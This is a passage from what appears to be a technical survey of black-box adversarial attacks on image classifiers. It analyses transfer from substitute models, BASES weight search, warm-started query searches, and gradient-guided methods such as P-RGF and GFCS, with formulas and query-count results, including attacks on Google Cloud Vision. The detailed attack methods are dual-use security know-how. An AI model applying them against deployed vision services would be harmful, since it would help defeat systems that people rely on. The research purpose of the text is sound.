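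Yao and colleagues tested the theory by using 54 small networks to attack a larger one on MNIST, a clothing dataset of similar size, and CIFAR10. Attacks succeeded more often as they added models, up to 18 in a single attack. The evidence that diversity helps is weaker. They split the error into the loss of the models' average prediction and the variance of their predictions, where more variance means less error. In the experiments the variance was ten to a hundred times smaller than the loss, so by this measure disagreement between the models contributed little. In its basic form, the bound also assumes that the target comes from the same population as the substitutes, which an attacker facing a commercial service cannot check.

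### How many candidates to test

Even with these techniques, some targets resist. One targeted attack in Wang and colleagues' tests, crafted on ResNet-50, fooled VGG-16 and a vision transformer called Swin on 5.0% of pictures each. At that rate, a single test will probably fail, but the attacker can send more candidates. If each one succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

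P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05 and n = 20, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An attacker who stops at the first success would use about 13 queries on average. To reach 90%, they would need a budget of 45 queries.

| Transfer rate | 1 test | 5 tests | 20 tests | 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Doubling a low transfer rate roughly halves the number of tests needed for the same chance of success, so improving transfer offline saves queries.

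The formula suits an attacker who will accept any successful picture and draws each candidate from a different seed. It is too optimistic for an attacker who must use one particular beagle photograph. The 5% is an average over seeds, and some photographs lie so close to the boundary of the "fire engine" region that almost any decent candidate made from them will cross it, while others lie so far away that none will. Candidates from one seed also tend to fail together because the attacker makes them with the same substitutes, so their perturbations are similar.

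Suppose, as an extreme case, that candidates from a tenth of seeds succeed half the time and candidates from the rest never do. The average transfer rate is still 5%, but 20 candidates from one randomly chosen seed now have only about a 10% chance of producing a success, because nine seeds in ten never produce one. Any variation in p between seeds lowers this chance, because 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is a concave function of p, so its average over seeds is less than its value at the average p.

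In this example, an attacker who can choose between seeds should switch after one failure, because a second candidate from the failed seed has a 2.6% chance of success, compared with 5% for one from a new seed. Ordering the seeds by expected difficulty beforehand can save more queries. An attacker who has only one seed can use different substitutes or transformations for each candidate, which makes them less likely to fail together but doesn't move the seed closer to the boundary.

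### What the attacker learns from one answer

A success completes the attack on that picture, but the attacker learns little from a failure they expected. In information theory, an outcome of probability q carries −log₂ q bits of information. If the candidate had a 5% chance of success, a success carries 4.3 bits and a failure 0.07, for an average of 0.29 bits per test. The returned label may add some information. If the label is "basset hound", the picture has at least left the "beagle" region, though the attacker can't tell whether it has moved closer to "fire engine".

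Confidence scores let the attacker compare failed candidates. Suppose the attacker wants the label "fire engine", and the target labels two candidates "beagle" but gives "fire engine" a score of 0.01 for one and 0.20 for the other. The attacker couldn't tell the two results apart from the labels alone, but with the scores knows which candidate to build on and can try to work out what made it better.

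### BASES: choosing the weights with the target's answers

In most ensemble attacks, every substitute has the same weight. Adjusting the weights according to the substitutes' own gradients doesn't seem to help much. Wang and colleagues call equal weighting suboptimal, but in their untargeted tests it averaged 66.8%, against 67.1% and 65.3% for two attacks that adapt the weights. Cai and colleagues' attack, BASES, adapts them to the target's answers instead. With 20 substitutes it proceeds as follows:

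1. The attacker gives every substitute a weight of 0.05, runs PGD on the weighted loss, and sends the candidate to the target. If the target answers "fire engine", the attack is over.
2. Otherwise, the attacker picks one substitute and makes two new sets of weights, one with that substitute's weight raised by 0.005 and one with it lowered by 0.005. They rescale each set to add up to 1.
3. They run PGD again with each set and send the two resulting candidates to the target.
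4. If both fail, they compute the margin loss from the target's scores and keep the weights and perturbation with the lower loss.
5. They move on to the next substitute and repeat until a candidate works or the query budget runs out.

The inner loop runs PGD on the attacker's machine and uses no queries. The outer loop queries the target to search for the weights w that minimise the target's loss on x*(w), the picture that the inner loop produces with those weights.

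This search is much smaller than one over pixels. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so estimating the target's gradient one value at a time takes 301,056 queries, two for each value. Trying each of the 20 weights in both directions takes 40. Each query is also more useful, because every picture that BASES sends is the result of a full attack on 20 models, while a small change to one pixel rarely has a visible effect on the target.

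BASES can only find images that some set of ensemble weights produces, so if none of those images fools the target, more queries won't help. Cai and colleagues tested whether imprecise feedback was also limiting the search by giving it the exact gradient of the target's loss. The results were about the same, so the main limit was probably the range of images the ensemble could produce.

BASES was tested on 1,000 pictures with models from Torchvision, a public library, and a perturbation limit of 16. The table compares its targeted attacks with those of GFCS, which searches along the gradients of one substitute at a time, and TREMBA, which searches over the inputs to a trained generator of perturbations. BASES was allowed 50 queries, and the other two were allowed 500.

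| Target | BASES: success, average queries | GFCS: success, average queries | TREMBA: success, average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 95.9%, 3.0 | 89.1%, 101 | 89.2%, 92 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.4%, 1.8 | 95.2%, 76 | 90.5%, 70 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 99.7%, 1.8 | 92.9%, 86 | 85.1%, 100 |

These averages leave out failed attempts. If each failure on VGG-19 counts as 50 queries, the average for BASES rises from 3.0 to about 4.9, which is still very low.

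Much of the success came before any feedback. The first candidate, with equal weights, fooled DenseNet-121 on 75.5% of pictures. In a smaller test of 100 pictures on VGG-19, it succeeded on 54%, and later queries raised this to 96%. The increase may not be due to the changed weights alone, because BASES appears to start each run of PGD from the previous perturbation, which gives later candidates more steps. A later benchmark disputes how much this kind of feedback adds to a strong transfer attack.

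The ensemble was also well matched to the targets. It included two relatives of VGG-19, two of DenseNet-121 and one of ResNeXt-50, all trained on ImageNet. GFCS used the same 20 substitutes, but TREMBA's generator was trained on only four. With only four substitutes, BASES still did better than TREMBA at low query counts, but TREMBA could overtake it with more queries.

A comparison with the Simulator Attack, which also requires a collection of ready-made models, supports the same conclusion. With the same 16 networks on TinyImageNet, BASES succeeded on every picture and needed an average of 1.5 to 2.0 queries per targeted attack, while the Simulator Attack needed 1,959 to 2,558. The median for BASES was one query, so it never changed the weights for most pictures. An attacker who has that many similar models seems to gain more by attacking them together than by training an imitator on them.

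Cai and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose model and training data they did not know. Their untargeted attacks on 100 pictures, with a limit of 12, succeeded on 91% with an average of 2.9 queries. TREMBA's developers had reported 8 queries in a similar test. An attack succeeded if it changed the top label to any other. The service usually returns about ten labels per picture, from general objects to particular species, so a change from "beagle" to "dog" would presumably have counted.

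When a target returns only labels, the attacker cannot compare the two failures in step 4. Cai and colleagues instead ran the weight search against VGG-19 on their own machine, stored the candidate from each round, and sent the stored candidates to the real target one at a time. This fooled five of six targets on nearly all of 100 pictures. On the sixth, ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer with only one relative in the ensemble, success rose from 18% with the first candidate to 63% by the end of the series. Five independent candidates, each with an 18% chance of success, would have been enough to reach 63%. The series was probably much longer than that, since searches in the study could run to 50 queries, and the slow rise suggests that many candidates were failing on the same pictures.

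## Starting a query search from a candidate that failed

An attacker who can make more than one query can still use a failed candidate as the starting point for a query search. Suya and colleagues tested this idea, often called a warm start, in their 2019 study.

### The algorithm

For each seed x, the attacker crafts a candidate x′ by running 100 steps of PGD on the sum of the substitutes' losses, then tests x′ once on the target. If x′ fails, the attacker starts a query search from it. The attacker can choose seeds at random or try promising ones first, and can periodically retrain the substitutes on the target's outputs.

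The researchers tried two searches, NES (natural evolution strategies) and AutoZOOM. Both probe random directions and estimate the target's gradient from its scores. The researchers did not steer the search with the substitutes' gradients, because those were almost perpendicular to the target's.

In NES, each step of a targeted attack has the form

x′ₜ₊₁ = Π(x′ₜ + λ · sign(ĝₜ))

where ĝ is the estimated gradient of the target's score for the wanted label. The projection Π cuts back any pixel value that is more than ε from its value in x, the original seed. Suppose ε is 0.05 and a pixel has the value 0.50 in the beagle photograph and 0.55 in the candidate. The search can then move it anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. If the attacker measured the limit from the candidate instead, the pixel could reach 0.60, which is twice the permitted change. AutoZOOM was built for a limit on Euclidean size,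 so the researchers added the same kind of cut after each of its steps.

A search from the candidate therefore covers the same set of pictures as a search from the seed. Starting from the candidate won't help if no picture in that set fools the target, but if some do, it may let the search reach one before the queries run out.

### How many queries the better start saved

The experiments used 1,000 seed images each from MNIST and CIFAR10 and 100 from ImageNet. Attacks on ordinary models were targeted, and to make them hard, the researchers chose the label to which the model gave the lowest probability. The CIFAR10 target was a DenseNet with 93.1% accuracy, and the substitutes were three much simpler networks. The ImageNet target was another DenseNet, with ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19 as substitutes. Perturbations were limited to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR10 and ImageNet.

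Each search on the smaller images had a limit of 4,000 queries. The paper gives a limit of 10,000 for ImageNet, but the average query counts it reports there are well above that, so the actual limit must have been higher or applied to something other than queries.

The table shows the average number of queries per adversarial example, which is the total used on all seeds, including those that failed, divided by the number of successes. The last two columns cover only the seeds whose candidates failed the first test.

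| Dataset and search | Candidates that transferred | All seeds, search from seed | All seeds, hybrid | Failed candidates only, search from seed | Failed candidates only, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 62.8% | 1,610 | 282 | 3,248 | 770 |
| MNIST, NES | 62.8% | 3,284 | 1,000 | 8,254 | 3,376 |
| CIFAR10, AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 1,203 | 276 | 2,143 | 781 |
| CIFAR10, NES | 63.6% | 1,091 | 340 | 1,632 | 934 |
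| ImageNet, AutoZOOM | 3.4% | 44,354 | 30,089 | 45,166 | 31,174 |
| ImageNet, NES | 3.4% | 18,797 | 14,430 | 19,030 | 14,939 |

The hybrid used 69% to 82% fewer queries on the smaller images, but only 32% and 23% fewer on ImageNet. The paper claims a saving of at least a third for every ordinary target, but both ImageNet figures are below that. Success rates also rose, except for NES on ImageNet, where the rate stayed at 100%. With AutoZOOM on CIFAR10, for example, the rate rose from 92.9% to 98.2% because more searches finished within the limit.

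The figure of 276 for CIFAR10 is easy to reconstruct. Out of 1,000 seeds, 636 produce a candidate that transfers. The attack succeeds on 982 seeds in all, so the other 346 successes come from the search, at 781 queries each:

(1,000 × 1 + 346 × 781) / 982 ≈ 276

The first term is the single test that every seed receives. The 781 already includes the queries wasted on the 18 seeds that never succeed. If each of those seeds used its full 4,000 queries, they account for 72,000 of the attack's 271,000 queries, more than a quarter.

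On CIFAR10, direct transfers account for about 500 of the 927 queries saved, and starting searches from failed candidates accounts for about 400. This split is estimated from the study's figures, which imply that an attacker who tested every candidate but began each search at the original seed would have needed roughly 700 queries per success. On ImageNet, where few candidates transfer, the better starting point accounts for about 90% of the saving with NES.

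Starting from the failed candidate helped quite consistently. The original seed was the better starting point for at most 28 of the 1,000 digit pictures. The researchers expected other query searches to benefit too, because the method changes only where the search begins.

A 2023 survey by Suya and colleagues found a much larger reduction in queries with a different search. They crafted candidates on four substitutes, then ran Square Attack on the seeds whose candidates failed. This averaged 117 queries, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack alone and 1,242 for ODS-RGF, a newer attack that uses the same substitutes to choose query directions. The ODS-RGF paper had compared the two attacks without using the substitutes for Square Attack.

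That result is good evidence for testing candidates first, but we can't infer much from it about starting points. If 95% of the candidates had transferred, the average would have been about 117 queries even if the remaining searches had taken as many queries as before. The survey doesn't report the transfer rate in this experiment.

A better starting point can also save queries without a substitute. *Copy and Paste* (Diehl, Brunner and Knoll, 2019) reduced the queries needed by Boundary Attack, a label-only search, by 81% on ImageNet by choosing its starting points more carefully. One of its methods copies small patches from other images. The 2019 hybrid study compared candidates only with unaltered seeds, so an attacker with no substitutes might achieve part of the same saving.

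The idea also needs some adjustment for targets that return only labels. Boundary Attack must begin with a picture that already has the wanted label, which a failed candidate by definition does not. Other label-only searches look for a direction instead. As Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, describe them, the attacker picks a direction θ from the seed x and measures how far they must go to reach the wanted label:

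g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λ·θ/‖θ‖ gets that label

They then change the direction θ to make this distance smaller. A failed candidate can supply the first direction, because enlarging the same change may still produce the wanted label. In a targeted attack, the change may never produce that label, no matter how large it is. Suya and colleagues thought their method would probably help when the target gives less feedback, but all their experiments used full confidence scores.

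### Robust targets

The same method at first saved few queries against adversarially trained targets, which are built to resist attacks. The researchers switched to untargeted attacks for these models. On CIFAR10, the method cut AutoZOOM's queries per success from 2,632 to 2,532 (3.8%) and NES's from 7,371 to 7,317 (0.7%). On digits, it saved less than 1% for AutoZOOM and 17% for NES, but fewer than 8% of the attacks succeeded.

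The researchers speculated that ordinary and robust models are vulnerable in different places, because ordinary models rely on noisier features of an image. A perturbation that exploits those features would then give the search a poor start against a robust target. To test this, they replaced the three ordinary CIFAR10 substitutes with two adversarially trained ones, a DenseNet and a ResNet.

| Substitutes | Target | Candidates that transferred | Queries saved, AutoZOOM | Queries saved, NES |
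|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary | Ordinary | 63.6% | 77.1% | 68.9% |
| Two robust | Ordinary | 18.4% | 35.7% | 31.2% |
| Three ordinary | Robust | 10.1% | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| Two robust | Robust | 40.7% | 20.5% | 32.1% |

Matching the substitutes to the target helped for both robust and ordinary targets, which fits the conjecture about features but doesn't prove it. The robust substitutes were also much larger networks than the ordinary ones, so size or design may have contributed.

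AutoZOOM saved only 20.5% of its queries even though 40.7% of the candidates transferred, because most of the queries went to seeds on which the attack never succeeded. When AutoZOOM started from the original seeds, it failed on 357 of the 1,000. At 4,000 queries each, these failures used about 1.43 million of the attack's 1.69 million queries. A better starting point saves none of these queries if the search still fails. A direct transfer also saves little when the search would have succeeded quickly from the original seed.

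Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, found the same pattern with larger ImageNet models and a size limit of 4/255. BASES, the attack that adjusts the weights of its substitutes, fooled a strongly robust vision transformer on 1.26% of pictures with ordinary substitutes and 12.55% with robust ones. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, switching to robust substitutes reduced its success from 81.08% to 17.94%. Averaged across all the attacks they tested, the switch lowered success against this target by 35 percentage points. The right substitutes therefore help a great deal in relative terms, but most attacks at this limit still fail against the strongest robust targets.

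These results seem to contradict *Defense That Attacks*, in which robust substitutes had a slight advantage even against ordinary targets. But that study used only mildly robust models, and its attacks had a limit four times as large. Djilani and colleagues used highly ranked robust models, and suggest that mildly and extremely robust substitutes may behave differently.

There is limited evidence on whether a substitute's degree of robustness matters. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR10 models by robustness and randomly picked one substitute from each tenth of the ranking. The correlation between a substitute's robustness and how well its attacks transferred ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack, and the paper concludes that robustness is not a significant factor. However, with only ten substitutes,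 the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

An attacker may not know whether the target is robust. Suya and colleagues tested all 31 combinations of their five CIFAR10 substitutes and found no ensemble that worked well against both ordinary and robust targets. Adversarial examples made with all five transferred to the ordinary target 63.5% of the time but to the robust one only 9.5% of the time, no better than those made with the three ordinary models alone. They guessed that PGD reduces the summed loss mainly by fooling the ordinary models, because those are easier to fool. They suggest that an attacker could try different ensembles on the first few seeds and continue with the one that transfers best.

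Later work makes a mixed ensemble look more promising. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) combines four ordinary and two adversarially trained substitutes, and reports better results than earlier ensemble methods on 16 ordinary targets and much better results on eight robust targets. The 2019 failure may therefore have come from simply adding the losses rather than from a basic conflict between the two kinds of model.

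### Retraining on the search's by-products

During a search, the target labels some pictures made by random changes to estimate the gradient, and others made by the steps that follow the estimate. The researchers kept only the pictures from these steps, which move towards the target's decision boundary, and added them to a training set that began with the 1,000 seeds. Whenever the set grew larger than the dataset's standard training set, they took a random sample from it. They retrained the substitutes after every 50 seeds on MNIST and every 100 on CIFAR10. They did not try retraining on ImageNet because it required too much computation.

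To measure the effect, they crafted candidates from 1,000 new pictures and tested them on the target. The table shows the results for ordinary targets when the attacker also started each search from a candidate.

| Dataset and search | Transfer rate, fixed substitutes | Transfer rate, retrained substitutes | Queries per success, fixed | Queries per success, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 60.6% | 74.7% | 282 | 194 |
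| MNIST, NES | 60.6% | 76.9% | 1,000 | 671 |
| CIFAR10, AutoZOOM | 65.6% | 19.7% | 276 | 459 |
| CIFAR10, NES | 65.6% | 40.7% | 340 | 427 |

On MNIST digits, retraining reduced the number of queries the attack needed by about a third, and the retraining itself used no additional queries. It raised the transfer rate slightly even against the robust MNIST target, from 3.4% to about 5%. Retraining also made the ordinary substitutes more robust. After retraining with NES, PGD fooled all of them together on only 25.2% of images, down from 96.6%.

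On CIFAR10, retraining sharply lowered the substitutes' transfer rate, especially when the searches started from the original seeds. In that case, the rate fell from 65.6% to 8.6% with AutoZOOM. Against the robust CIFAR10 target, retraining made almost no difference. Even with the weakened substitutes, the hybrid attack on the ordinary target needed only 459 queries per success, compared with 1,203 for a search without substitutes.

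The researchers did not know why retraining failed on CIFAR10. They suggested that pictures from one search are too similar to their seed and to one another to teach a model much. They also pointed to earlier findings that digit classifiers learn well from unusual examples, while classifiers of more realistic pictures learn better from typical ones. Both ideas are plausible, particularly since the substitutes had only 1,000 ordinary pictures to balance the altered ones. The researchers proposed adding more ordinary pictures or leaving some substitutes unchanged, but tested neither. In their summary, *USENIX Security 2020*, they called it an open question whether retraining could work on complex datasets.

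Retraining the substitute during the attack can apparently help if the attacker does it differently. LeBA, which came out the following year, reduced queries on ImageNet by training its substitute to predict how the target's scores change. *Query Attack by Multi-Identity Surrogates* (2021) describes QueryNet, in which the attacker stores every past query and answer and retrains several substitutes on them throughout the attack, adjusting the networks' designs as well as their parameters. The attacker also uses the target's answers to decide how much to trust each substitute. According to the paper, the substitutes quickly become more like the target. So the failure on CIFAR10 shows a problem with retraining on the labels alone, which is only one way of using the by-products.

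### Choosing which seeds to attack first

So far the attacker has had to attack every seed. Many attackers would be content with a few successes from a large pool, and for them the average number of queries is misleading because seeds differ so much. Among the NES searches that followed a failed candidate on ImageNet, the 10% that needed the fewest queries averaged 1,522, compared with 14,828 for all 100 pictures. On CIFAR10, the corresponding averages were 51 and 933.

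Suya and colleagues use this variation in a two-phase attack. In the first phase, the attacker crafts a candidate for every seed and tests each one once, without starting any searches. They order the candidates by how many substitutes each one fools, and break ties by how few PGD steps it needed. They reason that a seed that is easy to attack on the substitutes probably lies near a large vulnerable region of the target too. This ordering requires no queries.

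Against the robust CIFAR10 target with ordinary substitutes, finding ten direct transfers took an average of 20.4 queries, compared with 100.8 in random order. Finding 50 took 218 queries instead of 497. The advantage shrinks as the attacker works through the pool, since they eventually test every candidate in either order.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that predicting whether a particular adversarial example will transfer is practically impossible. Its experiments compared two substitutes that differed only in their initial random weights. Among the examples that fooled at least one target, the two agreed on transferability in only 14% of cases for targeted attacks and 27% for untargeted ones.

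The two results are compatible, because an attacker with a large pool of candidates doesn't need accurate predictions. About half of the first 20 candidates in the 2019 ordering failed, compared with about nine in ten expected in random order. The ordering doesn't help an attacker who needs one particular picture to work.

In the second phase, the attacker searches from the candidates that failed, starting with those that have the lowest margin loss. This loss is like the one in BASES, but it is computed from the logarithms of the scores that the target has already returned, and it is never below zero.

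On the same robust target, the first phase found about 101 direct transfers. The table shows how many queries the attacker needed for further successes with AutoZOOM.

| Further successes | Ordered by the target's scores | Ordered by difficulty on the substitutes | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,248 | 3,465 | 26,336 |
| 20 | 1,560 | 4,982 | 58,247 |
| 50 | 2,739 | 29,203 | 150,060 |
| 100 | 6,229 | 51,962 | 301,635 |

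The 1,248 queries probably include the 1,000 tests from the first phase, since the next ten successes took only 312 more. If so, the first ten searches to succeed used about 25 queries each. The target's response to a single query predicted difficulty much better than anything the attacker could measure on these substitutes.

However, the comparison with random order exaggerates the benefit. In random order, the attacker spends up to 4,000 queries on each seed before trying the next, and more than a third of the remaining seeds never succeed. An attacker with no ordering could avoid much of that waste by moving on after, say, 100 queries and returning to the hard seeds only if necessary, but the study did not test this.

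Much of the gain in the complete attack also comes from testing candidates before starting any search. If the attacker picks seeds at random and searches each one to the end, the first ten successes against the robust target take 24,054 queries. Testing the candidates first, in random order, reduces this to about 101. Ranking them lowers it further to 20.4, and a perfect ranking would need ten.

On ImageNet, the first targeted success took 28 queries, compared with 15,046 when seeds were attacked in random order. Ten successes from the 100 seeds took 78,844 queries instead of 285,855, although an attacker who knew beforehand how many queries each seed needed would have used only 34,949.

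Ordering by the target's scores worked less well when the ImageNet searches started from the original photographs. The first success took 32,490 queries on average, compared with 22,178 in random order, and the ordering helped only when the attacker wanted more successes. The researchers speculate that ImageNet models overfit to natural photographs, so their scores on unaltered pictures would poorly predict how hard those pictures are to attack. For the model, candidates are no longer quite like natural photographs, so its scores for them may be more informative.

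## Using the substitute's gradients to choose queries

Once the attacker in Suya and colleagues' study starts a query search, it doesn't use the substitutes again until the next seed. The search probes random directions, most of which are nearly useless. But the attacker can compute a substitute's gradient at every picture the search reaches, and several attacks use this gradient to choose the next queries.

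### Why random directions are expensive

Let ℓ(x) be a loss that the attacker computes from the target's scores and wants to raise, and let u₁ to u_q be random directions of length 1. The random gradient-free method, or RGF, estimates the gradient of ℓ as

ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ [(ℓ(x + σuᵢ) − ℓ(x)) / σ] · uᵢ

The term in square brackets is the slope of the loss along uᵢ, measured over a short distance σ. A positive slope moves the estimate towards uᵢ, and a negative slope moves it away. One estimate takes q queries, plus one for ℓ(x). NES, which Suya and colleagues used, measures the loss on both sides of x, so it uses two queries per direction.

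An estimate with cosine c to the true gradient captures c² of the gradient's squared length. In a space of D dimensions, the squared cosine between a random direction and the gradient averages 1/D, so each probe reveals very little when D is large. An RGF estimate captures on average

q / (D + q − 1)

of the squared gradient. For a digit with 784 pixel values, 50 directions capture 6%. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, D is 150,528 and the same 50 directions capture 0.033%. Reaching 6% there would take about 9,600 directions at every step. Searches on photographs still succeed because an attacker can make progress with a poor estimate, but they need many steps.

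### P-RGF: leaning the probes towards the substitute's gradient

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, replaced the random directions with directions that lean towards the substitute's gradient. In their attack, P-RGF (prior-guided RGF), v is the substitute's gradient at the current picture, scaled to length 1, and each probe is

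uᵢ = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · rᵢ

where rᵢ is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to v. With λ = 1, every probe points along v. With λ = 1/D, the probes favour v no more than any other direction.

The best λ depends on α, the cosine between v and the target's gradient ∇ℓ. (If α is negative, the attacker reverses v.) Only the direction of the estimate matters to the attack, so Cheng and colleagues measure its error after the most favourable rescaling, as the minimum over k ≥ 0 of E‖∇ℓ − kĝ‖². Solving for k gives an error of ‖∇ℓ‖²(1 − F), where

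F = (∇ℓ · E[ĝ])² / (‖∇ℓ‖² · E‖ĝ‖²)

is the share of the squared gradient that the estimate captures.

For very small σ, each slope equals uᵢ · ∇ℓ. Averaging over the random rᵢ multiplies the part of the gradient along v by λ and the rest by (1 − λ)/(D − 1). Substituting this into F gives

F = a² / [(1 − 1/q)·b + a/q]

a = λα² + (1 − λ)(1 − α²)/(D − 1)

b = λ²α² + (1 − λ)²(1 − α²)/(D − 1)²

The a/q term comes from the noise of averaging only q probes. Setting the derivative of F to zero and writing M for D + 2q − 2, Cheng and colleagues obtain

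λ* = (1 − α²)(α²M − 1) / (2α²Dq − α⁴DM − 1)

when α² lies between 1/M and (2q − 1)/M. Below that range λ* is 0, and above it λ* is 1. The table works this out for a photograph with 150,528 values and 50 probes. The percentages are shares of the squared gradient.

| Cosine α | Substitute's gradient alone | Random directions alone | Best weight λ* | P-RGF mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010% | 0.033% | 0.011 | 0.036% |
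| 0.02 | 0.040% | 0.033% | 0.025 | 0.047% |
| 0.025 | 0.063% | 0.033% | 0.17 | 0.063% |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 0.033% | 1 | 0.25% |

λ* reaches 1 at a cosine of only 0.026. The attacker then skips the 50 probes and steps along the substitute's gradient, which saves many queries.

The attacker doesn't know α but can estimate it with few queries. One query gives the slope along v, which is α‖∇ℓ‖, and dividing this by the gradient's length ‖∇ℓ‖ gives α. To estimate that length, the attacker measures the slope in ten random directions, averages the squares, multiplies by D and takes the square root. Cheng and colleagues repeat the length estimate only every ten steps because the length changes slowly.

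λ* is the best weight for this way of sampling, which is not necessarily the best way to use 50 queries. In the second row, an attacker could measure the slope along v with one query and the slopes along 49 random directions perpendicular to v and to one another with the rest. Adding up the directions, each multiplied by its own slope, would capture about 0.073%, compared with 0.047% for the mixture.

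In the experiments, the attacker used ResNet-152 as the substitute for untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a limit on the Euclidean size of the perturbation. The table gives the average number of queries for successful attacks. At least 96% of attacks succeeded in every column.

| Target | Random directions | λ fixed at 0.5 | λ fixed at 0.05 | λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,309 | 1,119 | 1,021 | 745 |
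| VGG-16 | 749 | 710 | 624 | 331 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 635 | 511 | 265 |

A fixed weight of one half saved only 5% to 15% of the queries, while recalculating the weight during the attack saved 43% to 61%, so most of the benefit came from relying on the substitute more when it was more reliable.

### Taking a set of directions from the substitute

In P-RGF, the substitute supplies one direction at a time and random probes supply the rest. In *Subspace Attack*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) took all the directions from substitutes. To find out how many dimensions a search needs, they first confined an existing search to random subspaces on CIFAR10 images, which have 3,072 values each. The results barely changed once the subspace had more than 500 dimensions. They then built subspaces from the gradients of up to nine other networks. These lay closer to the target's gradient than random subspaces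 of the same size, and the attacks failed less often.

At each step of the full attack, the attacker picks one substitute at random and computes its gradient with some of the network's units switched off. This technique, called dropout, yields a different gradient each time, so a few substitutes can supply many directions. The attacker then uses two queries to decide whether to shift the running estimate of the target's gradient towards the new direction or away from it, so even a gradient that points the wrong way is useful.

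In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 that changed each pixel value by at most 0.05, Yan and colleagues' method took a mean of 462 queries and a median of 96, and it failed 1.1% of the time. Bandits, the query search it builds on, took a mean of 887 and a median of 222, and failed 4.2% of the time. Yan and colleagues also report that their method works with substitutes trained on a small dataset that shares no pictures with the target's training data.

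Another group of attacks estimates no gradient at all. In SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack), the attacker takes a fixed-length step along some direction, tries the opposite step if that doesn't help, and keeps whichever one improves the loss. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) replaces SimBA's directions with ones from a substitute. In this version, SimBA-ODS (output-diversified sampling), the direction is

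d = ∇(w · z(x)) / ‖∇(w · z(x))‖

where z(x) is the list of the substitute's raw scores and w gives each label a random weight between −1 and 1. A step along d changes the substitute's scores in some random combination. The attacker never tries a direction that, near the current picture, would leave every score unchanged, and most directions are of that kind. For Inception-v3, which takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, this cuts the search from 268,203 dimensions to at most 1,000. The trick relies on what the substitute has learned: networks with random parameters did not produce varied outputs on the target.

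Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, use these directions only as a fallback. Their attack, GFCS (gradient first, coimage second), proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker computes the gradient of the margin loss on a randomly chosen substitute and tries a step along it, then the opposite step.
2. If either step improves the target's loss, the attacker keeps it and returns to the full set of substitutes.
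3. If neither does, the attacker tries the gradient of another substitute.
4. After all the substitutes have failed at the same picture, the attacker tries SimBA-ODS directions until one helps, and then goes back to gradients.

Lord and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs per target, with ResNet-152 as the only substitute and a budget of 10,000 queries. The table gives the median number of queries.

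| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF, original settings | 128 | 62 | 282 |
| P-RGF, retuned | 48 | 16 | 90 |
| SimBA-ODS, original step length | 117 | 91.5 | 275 |
| SimBA-ODS, steps ten times as long | 15 | 11 | 36 |
| GFCS | 6 | 4 | 18 |

Much of the difference between the original attacks and GFCS came from their settings. Making SimBA-ODS's steps ten times longer cut its median number of queries by almost 90%. Lord and colleagues conclude that earlier attacks took steps that were too small when following the substitute's gradients.

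GFCS needs its fallback. With gradients alone, the attack succeeded on 59% of photographs for VGG-16, 76% for ResNet-50 and 38% for Inception-v3, compared with at least 98.6% for the full version. Using four substitutes instead of one raised the gradient-only success rate on Inception-v3 to 80% and halved the full attack's median query count to nine.

Lord and colleagues report medians because a few difficult pictures dominate the means. Medians are reasonable for comparing methods, but an attacker who pays for each query must also pay for the many queries that difficult pictures take. Lord and colleagues also tested GFCS in an easy setting, and it needed many more queries in Cai and colleagues' targeted tests.

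Lord and colleagues collected adversarial perturbations from many pictures, extracted the patterns that best summarised them, and gave these to SimBA as a fixed list of directions. SimBA did no better with this list than with simple low-frequency wave patterns, and both versions were far less efficient than GFCS. This suggests that a substitute is useful mostly because it provides information about the particular picture under attack, recomputed after every step.

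### Taking a distribution of perturbations

In CGAttack, described in *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020), the attacker models successful perturbations with a network, trained on the substitutes, that turns random noise z, drawn from a normal distribution, into a perturbation for a given picture x:

η = g(z; x, φ)

Here φ stands for the network's parameters. Different values of z give different perturbations for the same picture, so the network represents a distribution of perturbations. During the attack, the attacker keeps φ fixed and uses the target's answers to adjust only the distribution of z. The search therefore runs over noise that the network is already trained to turn into plausible attacks.

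*Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023), the paper on CGAttack's successor MCGAttack, explains why the attacker transfers only part of the model. Transferring the whole generator causes "surrogate bias" because the generator has fitted the substitutes' designs and training data, and the target differs in both. If the noise distribution stays adjustable, the attacker can use queries to correct some of this bias.

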